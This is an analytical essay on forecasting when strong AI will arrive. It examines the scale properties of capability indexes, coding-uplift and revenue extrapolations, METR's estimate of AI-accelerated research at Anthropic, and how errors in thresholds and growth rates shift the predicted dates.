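Because every measure of AI has unequal steps like these, Lewis concluded in the August 2026 essay on vertical axes that nobody can say how fast AI's ability is growing.

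An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, one unit always means the same amount. A forecaster needs an interval scale to compare rates of progress. To say that AI improved more this year than last, they have to know that a point means the same amount in both years.

A benchmark can at best rank models, because its scores don't show how much better one model is than another. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not necessarily 50% better. Some questions might be slightly harder than others or vastly harder, depending on which ones the examiner chose.

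The index addresses this problem by estimating how difficult each test is, but the spacing of its scale comes from the S-curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as much as one from 50% to 73%. When they tried a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100%, it fitted the scores about equally well. Lewis accepts that such a change would leave the overall trend much the same. The assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched, is more doubtful. Without it, the scores determine only the order of the models.

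A small calculation shows how much freedom this leaves. Replace each ability *C* by *x* = 2^((*C* − 130)/5), so that 5 points become a doubling, and turn each difficulty *D* into *y* in the same way. The formula for the score becomes:

score = *x*^*b* / (*x*^*b* + *y*^*b*), where *b* = 5*α*/ln 2

It predicts exactly the same scores as before, but the scale looks very different:

| Model | Original index | Relabelled index |
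|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 147 |

Relabelling the scale has turned steady growth of 14 points a year into sevenfold growth a year. Lewis argues that much the same relabelling explains the difference between the index's straight line and the exponential curve of METR's time horizons. METR's formula is also an S-curve, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability. Even the raw share of METR's tasks that a model completes gives a fairly straight line, with each additional 6% corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon.

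Taking hours literally as units of ability has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so the step from one to the other would count as more progress than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis compares this with human intelligence testing. IQ test makers rank people by their scores, then fit the ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because of this convention. IQ still predicts school results and job performance reasonably well. School examiners have also tried to join tests for successive ages into one long scale, much as Epoch AI joins benchmarks. Whether children's progress seems to speed up or slow down with age depends on the method, even though these examiners may have hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered,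 compared with Epoch AI's few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models.

### Does a forecast need equal units?

The argument is sound for claims about amounts, but a forecast of when strong AI will arrive is a different kind of claim. It requires a stable trend and a known threshold, and relabelling the axis changes both in the same way, so the predicted date stays the same.

Suppose someone had shown that strong AI corresponds to 194 points. The present score is 166 and rises by 14 points a year, so the wait is two years. On the relabelled scale, the threshold is about 7,100 and the present score is 147, growing sevenfold a year, so the wait is again two years. The same holds for any relabelling that keeps the order, because the trend still reaches the threshold on the same day.

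The forecaster also has to relabel the trend. Someone who saw only the second scale and extended its current slope as a straight line would expect to wait more than 24 years. The forecaster can usually see from the past record that a straight line is wrong, since growth that was steady on the first scale was not steady on the second. If the record is too short to tell, the forecaster is uncertain about *g*. That is a problem for the predictability condition, and equal units would not solve it.

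Even some claims about speed survive relabelling. At a sudden bend, the ratio of the new slope to the old one is the same on every smooth scale, so if growth doubled overnight in April 2024, it doubled on all of them. This helps check the claim that the index and the time horizons are nearly the same data. If they were exactly the same, they would bend at the same time and by the same factor. Epoch AI's estimates put the two bends six months apart, and one acceleration is more than twice the other. With so few models, that may be noise, but the two measures agree less well on changes of pace than on the overall trend.

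When the pace changes gradually, however, the same record shows steady progress on one scale and accelerating progress on the other, so Lewis is right that we can't tell from the data which description is true. We also can't tell from the data that one model is twice as capable as another, or that AI is halfway to strong AI.

A more damaging point in the essay is that the tests have changed. Many benchmarks from 2024 onward test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis found the newer benchmarks' slopes to be about one and a half times as steep as those of older ones, and suspects this produced some of the apparent acceleration in both the time horizons and the index. He admits the evidence is far from conclusive, because the method may have properly corrected for the steeper slopes.

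If Lewis is right, the meaning of a point changes over time, so this is no longer a harmless relabelling. In the example, if half the growth since 2024 came from tests that happen to suit the new models, the abilities behind the 194-point threshold would be four years away instead of two. One way to check would be to refit the index so that each model's score depends only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expects that most of the acceleration would remain.

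His doubts about what a score represents also remain, and equal units wouldn't resolve them. To set *T*, a forecaster needs only a ranking in which every system above some level is strong AI. An ordinal scale could provide that if it ranked models correctly. But when GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of it on software, so which of the two was closer to strong AI depended on the weight given to software.

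## Can AI's effect on research or revenue serve as the measure?

A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little until someone works out what a model with that score can do for people. A forecaster could instead measure AI's effect directly, by how much faster people work with it or how much they pay for it.

The AI Futures Project turned to these measures in August 2026 because it had trouble with *T*. It had been using METR's time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April it reported that Kokotajlo had lowered the 80%-success horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date more than six months earlier. By August, Lifland and colleagues found it unclear which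 horizon matched the milestone, or whether any finite one did.

### The uplift model

Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this excess grows exponentially. If the uplift is *u* now and *U* at the milestone, and the excess doubles every *d* months, the wait is:

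*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling of the uplift's excess over 1 every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time to other values that the project mentions.

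| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 now | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2 now | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now | spring 2030 |

The threshold matters much less here than the present value, and it is also easier to defend than a threshold set in hours. If engineers finish everything in a twentieth of the time, AI must have taken over at least 95% of the work that used to fill their day.

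That still doesn't show that the AI could manage without them. A reader of the August post objected that evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than any speed-up of human coders. If the output of people and AI simply adds up, an AI that could match the engineers by itself would give an uplift of only 2, which is Kokotajlo's estimate of today's uplift. If a person has to approve every step, uplift could reach 100 while the AI alone produced nothing. The project's figure lies between these cases. Its full model put the milestone at 32, and the forecasters lowered this to 20 because the model ignores that AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

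### Where the inputs come from

The AI Futures Project had estimates of present uplift ranging from almost nothing to fourfold. METR timed developers with and without AI and found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported uplifts with a geometric mean of 4 times. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole, where uplift is presumably lower than for coding alone.

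The growth rate comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Its excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the later survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The project therefore estimated when a model that good would normally have appeared, and using that later date lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

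These two surveys are hard to compare because the first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. The kind of average can matter a great deal. A discussion quoted in *wunan's Shortform* describes another Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the same responses show more than twice as much gain by the mean as by the median.

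People may also misjudge their own speed. One reply in that discussion points out that developers in METR's research overestimated how much AI helped them. The project answers that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration had increased, but even a constant exaggeration can distort it, because the model subtracts one from the uplift before calculating growth. If staff exaggerated their speed by 20% both times, true uplift went from 1.04 to 3.3, and the excess over one grew 56-fold instead of twelvefold. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on whether AI was making people 25% or 4% faster in 2025, which a survey can hardly determine.

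METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and said the results were little evidence about the overall risk. Even accurate answers might mislead, because an engineer may use AI to build tools twenty times as fast as by hand without speeding up the company's important work much, if nobody would otherwise have bothered to write those tools.

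### The AI Futures Model

The simple formula also leaves out the effect of faster coding on AI development, which the AI Futures Model includes. In that model, AI automates a growing share of coding tasks, so software improves faster and effective compute rises faster. The model can use time horizon, uplift or revenue to set the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives. Later milestones also depend on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

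After adjusting the model's output by judgment, the three forecasters gave these dates in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three ways of setting the milestone gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the methods share one model and one projection of effective compute, and the project admits that its members may have unconsciously picked inputs that fitted their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own inputs. Even with the shared model, his median is more than two years later than Kokotajlo's.

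### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift because companies keep accounts. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies had yearly revenue of about $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold a year. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. The formula from the first section gives log(5,000)/log(4.1), or about six years, so at that growth rate revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

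It is hard to see how AI companies could earn that much unless AI did most of the work that people now pay for, so the threshold is a fairly convincing upper bound on when strong AI will arrive. But strong AI could come much earlier, because competition can push prices far below the value of the work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects price to understate value for this reason. A $10 trillion threshold would bring the date forward to spring 2030. For the narrower coding milestone, the AI Futures Project suggested watching whether AI coding revenue would soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers.

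The growth rate is much less certain. Todd found that the companies' combined revenue, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. The yearly rate more than doubled over this period, even though revenue follows a fairly straight line on a logarithmic graph.

The companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even if neither company's growth rate rises. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company has 40 units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 5 units and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.2-fold in the second and 6.8-fold in the third.

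Growth in the total could approach Anthropic's rate, or Anthropic could slow down, as fast-growing companies usually do. Revenue would reach $100 trillion in the autumn of 2029 if it grew tenfold a year from the end of 2025, but not until 2038 if it only doubled each year. The project's members expected a slowdown soon, so their median estimates for current growth were five- to sevenfold a year.

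The AI Futures Model is meant to avoid this problem by tying revenue to ability. So far, revenue at the leading company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster can then estimate how slower construction of data centres, or AI that speeds up research, would affect revenue. But revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so a company short of chips might have a much better model but hardly any more revenue.

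### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI's effect on research comes from one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models.

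METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

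That interval leaves out part of the uncertainty. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 is presumably too high.

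A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused it. METR looked at training compute, hiring, data and algorithms, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, but only for October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

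Outsiders can't check that guess because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to withhold information that could help other developers. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had a stronger case than it was free to publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it.

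Small differences in such figures already matter for policy. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on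 what it expected from future models.

### From METR's estimate to 2027

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues arrived at the same figure in November. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in their model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the fastest progress. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

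They then tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather have by itself than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
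| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

These results, together with METR's report itself, moved the forecasters' dates into 2027.

A result that was so unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt the model, the result or both. Suppose that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. Bayes' rule would then raise the probability from 4% to only 18%. The forecasters moved much further, so they must have trusted METR more than in this example or trusted their own model less. They had some reason to, since Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report.

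The February 2027 date is the least convincing. The forecasters got it by keeping only the small minority of simulated histories in which AI had improved unusually fast. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2, the dates moved later. They listed several possible reasons the model had been wrong but couldn't settle on one.

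### Did AI cause the acceleration?

nostalgebraist, who traced the industry's 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, offers another explanation for Anthropic's similar one in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. The usual explanation was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

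In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, reasoning models show a single jump in performance and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. That difference could account for a doubling of Anthropic's pace without any help from AI. METR agrees that causes other than AI's help mattered in late 2025. It disagrees about October 2026, but its reasons are redacted.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, which the public models alone could suggest. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a milder change in slope, to 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted quite well. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by less than two points, about three weeks of progress.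 If these are versions of the same models, as dprkay believes, the graph contains fewer independent results than it appears to.

More data should help separate these explanations. If reasoning training caused the change, the score should keep rising at about 29 points a year. If AI is doing more and more of the research, it should rise faster and faster, unless something else holds research back.

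### What could hold research back

Researchers at Anthropic informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which seems hard to reconcile with progress that is only twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both could be true.

Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and growth in training compute has not sped up. If software normally provides between half and two thirds of the growth in effective compute, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual to double the overall growth rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since AI may not account for the whole acceleration.

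Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power stays the same, labour has to increase four- to ninefold for software to improve two to three times as fast. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more labour to keep up the new pace, and Cotra's rough estimate is that labour would have to increase about tenfold today.

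This makes the staff's twelvefold figure more believable but doesn't confirm it, since Cotra's estimate depends on METR's guess about the cause. It also shows how poorly anyone can measure present uplift. In August, Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift at 2. If it were 10 instead, the milestone at 20 would be about one doubling away.

Because of the square root, a hundred times as much AI labour makes research only ten times as fast if computing power stays the same. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this as well.

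The need for human judgment could also limit uplift. Suppose people must still spend a tenth of their former working time deciding what to build and checking whether the AI did it honestly. Uplift could then never exceed 10, however fast the AI became at everything else, and the trend would level off before reaching 20. Halstead raised a version of this worry in August, suggesting that AI's reliability and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill. But he also cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those tasks had verifiable answers, though, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks its researchers delegated to them.

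### From AI research to strong AI

An Automated Coder only has to replace programmers, and a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to replace AI researchers, so neither has to be able to argue a case in court or teach a class. METR's estimate has a similar limit, since most of the tests behind it have clear tasks and answers that a computer can check. An uplift of 20 in coding therefore could not by itself meet the implication condition.

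The project uses these milestones because it expects that an AI able to do AI research would soon build the rest. For the later stage it uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks and so goes somewhat beyond strong AI. In November the forecasters put the chance of this arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They were more confident that the AI researcher would arrive by then, so they thought the second step could easily take longer.

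How much longer depends on things that uplift doesn't measure, such as the time it takes to train a new AI model with each improvement. In August the project added training time to its forecasting model, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. Halstead thought the model might be missing other delays, so he set a minimum of six months for this stage in a quarter of his simulations. In some of the others, he capped the stage at two, five or ten years because the model left out faster hardware production.

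### Measures that change their own trend

The simple uplift model's constant doubling time can't hold for long if AI substantially speeds up its own development. If each doubling of the excess takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait for the Automated Coder falls from 21 months to 18, and it arrives in February 2028. If each takes 20% less time, it arrives in November 2027. Two or three staff surveys aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people, within a year.

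A forecaster can also count AI's effect twice. Until a correction in August, the AI Futures Model treated the current pace of progress as if people had achieved it alone, then added AI's contribution to future progress. AI was already contributing to the current pace, so the forecast dates were too early.

Revenue affects its own trend, because companies that earn more can buy more computing power, train better models and attract more paying customers. A fall in revenue would leave less money for training.

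People may also respond to the measurements. Since August, the project's dates have all assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, and its November update urges companies to pause or slow down.

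## What would a convincing argument have to show?

A date for strong AI is the conclusion of an argument, and a regular trend supplies only one of the premises. The full argument needs all of these:

1. The forecaster described strong AI precisely enough to check, and did so before working out the date.
2. One procedure gives comparable numbers for systems of different dates.
3. The numbers will keep growing at a rate within a stated range.
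4. The threshold also lies within a stated range.
5. There is a reason to expect the link between the measure and ability to hold at levels that no system has reached yet.

If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only 59% of the time. For a 90% chance that all five are true, each would need a chance of about 98%. If any premise were false, the argument would give no good reason to believe its date for strong AI, though strong AI could still be near.

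### The target, the procedure and the trend

The choice of target can affect a forecast more than anything else. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 expert survey that gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the target stayed the same, rewording the question changed the answers by 10 to 15 years.

The timelines forecast for AI 2027, by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting group FutureSearch, had an unusually exact target, the superhuman coder. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each copy must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project later switched to a somewhat weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, so the dates it forecast in 2025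 and in 2026 aren't directly comparable.

The second premise is hard to meet because a score depends on more than the model. Costa points out that it also depends on the version of the test, the prompts and tools, the computing allowed, the judge and the date. A change in any of these can raise the score while the model stays the same. Costa recommends choosing a panel of systems from across the old range of scores and retesting all of them whenever the test changes.

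For the third premise, the random-walk formula gives an error range if the record is long enough. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for the end of 2025 shows how easily people misjudge the rate of progress on individual tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score started at 72%, the median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 81%. In log odds, the forecasters expected twice as much progress as there was. But they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, so lowering every forecast by the same factor would not have helped.

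### How threshold error becomes date error

If the true threshold is *F* times the assumed one, and the measure doubles every *d* months, the date moves by *d* × log₂ *F* months. The table uses METR's original doubling time and the faster one that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

| Doubt about the threshold | Doublings | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
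| Threefold | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Hundredfold | 6.6 | 47 months | 24 months |
| 14,400-fold | 13.8 | 97 months | 50 months |

The last row is a real case from AI 2027. Lifland's 80% range for the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks ran from one month of work to 1,200 years. His median was ten years and Jurkovic's was six weeks, an 80-fold difference. At the 4.5-month doubling time they both used, an 80-fold increase takes 28 months.

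Errors in the threshold and the growth rate also compound. Suppose the threshold is between 200 and 20,000 hours, and the horizon starts from the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026. The horizon would reach the threshold in 15 to 39 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in 28 to 75 months if it doubles every 7 months. A forecaster who is unsure of both the threshold and the growth rate can therefore only place the date between spring 2027 and spring 2032.

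If a measure rises by a fixed amount each year, dividing an error in points by the yearly gain gives the error in the forecast date. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 14 points a year, so an error of 25 points, the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, would shift the date by about 21 months.

Fast growth shrinks all these errors, but it doesn't help if no score on the measure, however high, would imply strong AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of this. If growth became ten times as fast, the range of dates in the other 70% of cases would be a tenth as wide, but the 30% would stay the same. Fast growth also doesn't help if the measure tracks the wrong ability. If chess programs' ratings had risen twice as fast, the programs would have beaten the world champion years earlier, but they still would have been able to do nothing except play chess.

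In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, which was a small change by comparison. His median date for the Automated Coder moved by a year and a half, and the cut accounts for roughly a third of that.

He made the change because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and the AI Futures Project lists METR's measurement of the same model among the new data behind his faster growth rate. So Opus 4.6 brought the date closer in two ways. Its score on METR's tasks is evidence about *g*. If it was also more useful at work than he had expected of a model with that horizon, that is separate evidence about *T*. But a model may impress people simply because its horizon is long, in which case the same evidence is counted twice. To find out which happened, a forecaster would have to write down in advance what a model with a given horizon should be able to do at work, and then check.

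### Reasons for choosing a level

A threshold is most secure when it follows from the definition of the target, as in Nilsson's employment test. But somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks of training runs and 25% of complex programming tasks. They would score 52% on a test with equal numbers of both, and 74% if nine tenths of the tasks were checks. Whether the same agents passed a threshold of 70% would therefore depend on the mix of tasks.

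Theory could justify a threshold far above anything yet measured, as physics does for boiling water. The Direct Approach tried this for prediction error. For computing power, the theory is mostly missing. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) divide the forecast into how much computing there will be and what it will enable AI to do. They consider the first part tractable, since the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. The second part is hard. Exponential growth in computing produces only steady gains in ability if each gain takes several times as much computing as the last, but exponential gains if ability is proportional to computing. They think either is possible, or anything in between.

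A third approach is calibration, which compares systems' scores with how well the same systems do at work. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, and used his judgment to raise this to ten years on METR's tasks to allow for the difference between the two. By November 2026 some field data were available, and Naam compared them with benchmark horizons. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one when he matched the models, but 133 times when he used his estimate of the best horizon on 1 September. That fourfold difference, or two doublings, comes only from the choice of what to compare.

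Calibration also needs measurements at several points, because the conversion from benchmark horizon to work horizon may change as AI improves. Suppose a benchmark horizon of 8 hours once corresponded to 15 minutes at work, and a horizon of 32 hours now corresponds to 30 minutes. To reach the target of a month at work, or 167 hours, the work horizon has to double 8.4 times. If the ratio between the two horizons now stays fixed, the benchmark horizon also has to double 8.4 times, which takes 30 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the benchmark horizon still has to double twice for each doubling at work, it takes 60 months. Two noisy measurements aren't enough to tell whether the ratio will stay fixed or keep changing.

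No calibration can include a strong AI before one exists, but forecasters can test the method on lesser targets. For example, they could predict the score at which AI will manage a certain kind of office work unaided, then check whether it can do so at that score. A series of successes would be a good reason to trust the fifth premise, though not proof. There is hardly any such record so far, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

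### Adding up the missing steps

MIRI's 2013 essay also repeated standard advice from forecasting research to split a very uncertain question into parts and forecast each one. The benchmarks-and-gaps method in AI 2027 does this. The forecasters predicted when AI would master a demanding test, listed what such an AI would still lack, estimated how long each missing ability would take to develop, and added up the times.

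The test used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, which imitate the work of engineers at AI companies. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66, and the best AI score at the time was about 0.6. The forecasters counted 1.5 as mastery because they thought the best human could score about that. An S-curve fitted to past AI scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

They then estimated these gaps, in months of progress at the pace of 2024:

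| What the AI would still lack | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialising in an AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
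| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **43** | **33** | **75** |

The wait in calendar time could be shorter, because the method assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. Lifland's median date was December 2028. A month later, after correcting the model, he moved it to March 2030.

This method has an advantage over a single threshold because nobody has to claim that a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench implies a superhuman coder. Each milestone adds a requirement to the one before, and the last milestone is the superhuman coder by definition. Readers can also see where forecasters disagree. For example, FutureSearch expected that learning to work without tests or clear instructions would take three times as long as Lifland expected and six times as long as Jurkovic expected.

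These estimates are mostly guesses. For work without clear feedback, Lifland began with 1 to 18 months for taking away the AI's repeated scored attempts. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is much vaguer than that, then by 10 to 50% because the earlier steps would already have closed most of the gap. OpenAI's o3-mini combined these ranges into a final one of roughly 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic had a little more evidence. On METR's tasks of under an hour, AI succeeded at the messier ones in early 2025 at a rate it had passed 15 months earlier on the tidier ones. For longer tasks the delay was 7 months. A similar method could provide better evidence for the other gaps too, if someone built pairs of tests that differed in only one respect.

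A more serious objection is that people are bad at listing what a job requires. Critics of the method say that new gaps tend to appear once AI has crossed the old ones. The row for anything else is meant to allow for gaps the forecasters didn't think of, so no data can determine how large it should be. The method also still depends on the time horizon, which supplies the largest gap for both Lifland and Jurkovic. RE-Bench may add little. One critic showed that the predicted date for mastering it didn't fit the trend in time horizons, and the forecasters accepted that they might do better without RE-Bench.

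### Do the two conditions conflict?

Computing power has grown regularly, but it is only an indirect measure of progress toward strong AI. Success at real jobs is a more direct measure, but its record is short and uneven. The general reason may be that an input reflects many separate efforts, whose variations tend to average out, whereas the number of automated jobs could stay flat for years and then jump.

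Chess shows that the conditions don't contradict each other. Chess programs' ratings measured results, not effort or hardware, and still rose steadily. A high rating didn't imply strong AI, but the world champion's rating was an obvious threshold for the narrower question of when a program would beat the champion. Forecasters could watch programs approach that threshold long before they reached it because a single scale covered everyone from beginners to champions, but there is no such scale for strong AI.

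Revenue is a less clear counterexample. It measures what customers will pay for AI's work and has a fairly convincing upper threshold, but its growth rate has been far from constant. Software efficiency is one exception in the other direction. It is an input, remote from any job, yet its growth rate is still very uncertain.

Even a count of automated jobs could be regular enough to extrapolate. If a thousand jobs each switched to AI suddenly but at different times, the total would rise gradually. But if they all depended on the same missing ability, such as learning from months of experience, the total would jump when AI acquired it. How much the conditions conflict therefore depends on how many jobs share a bottleneck. OpenAI's uneven results suggest that different kinds of work will be automated at different times, but they come from one company's research and can't rule out a shared bottleneck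 elsewhere.

### When several measures agree

If no single measure is good enough, several that point to the same date may seem more convincing. How much they add depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose that *n* measures each give a date with a standard error of σ, and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of the average date is:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With three independent measures, the standard error falls to 58% of σ. If the measures have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, it falls only to 93%, and adding more measures could not bring it below 89%.

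Two forecasting methods can depend on the same assumption, as a correction to AI 2027 shows. In May 2025 Lifland changed how the model handled diminishing returns in software research. The change made the time-horizon method's median date 13 months later and the benchmarks-and-gaps date 8 months later. Before the correction, agreement between the two methods would partly have reflected a shared mistake.

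In August 2026, three ways of dating the Automated Coder agreed again. As a fourth check, Kokotajlo noted that at 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, the milestone would arrive in mid-2027. He called this "interesting convergence", but he had co-written the scenario. METR's report on Anthropic still surprised him less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues then compared simple extrapolations that don't share one model. Several of these start from data about Anthropic, though, so an error in those data could move their dates together.

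Costa measured this kind of dependence. The quantitative results in the audit came from 16 named sources, but most of the results came from METR. Squaring each source's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total gives the effective number of equal sources. It was 1.85, so the results were slightly more concentrated than if two sources had contributed equally.

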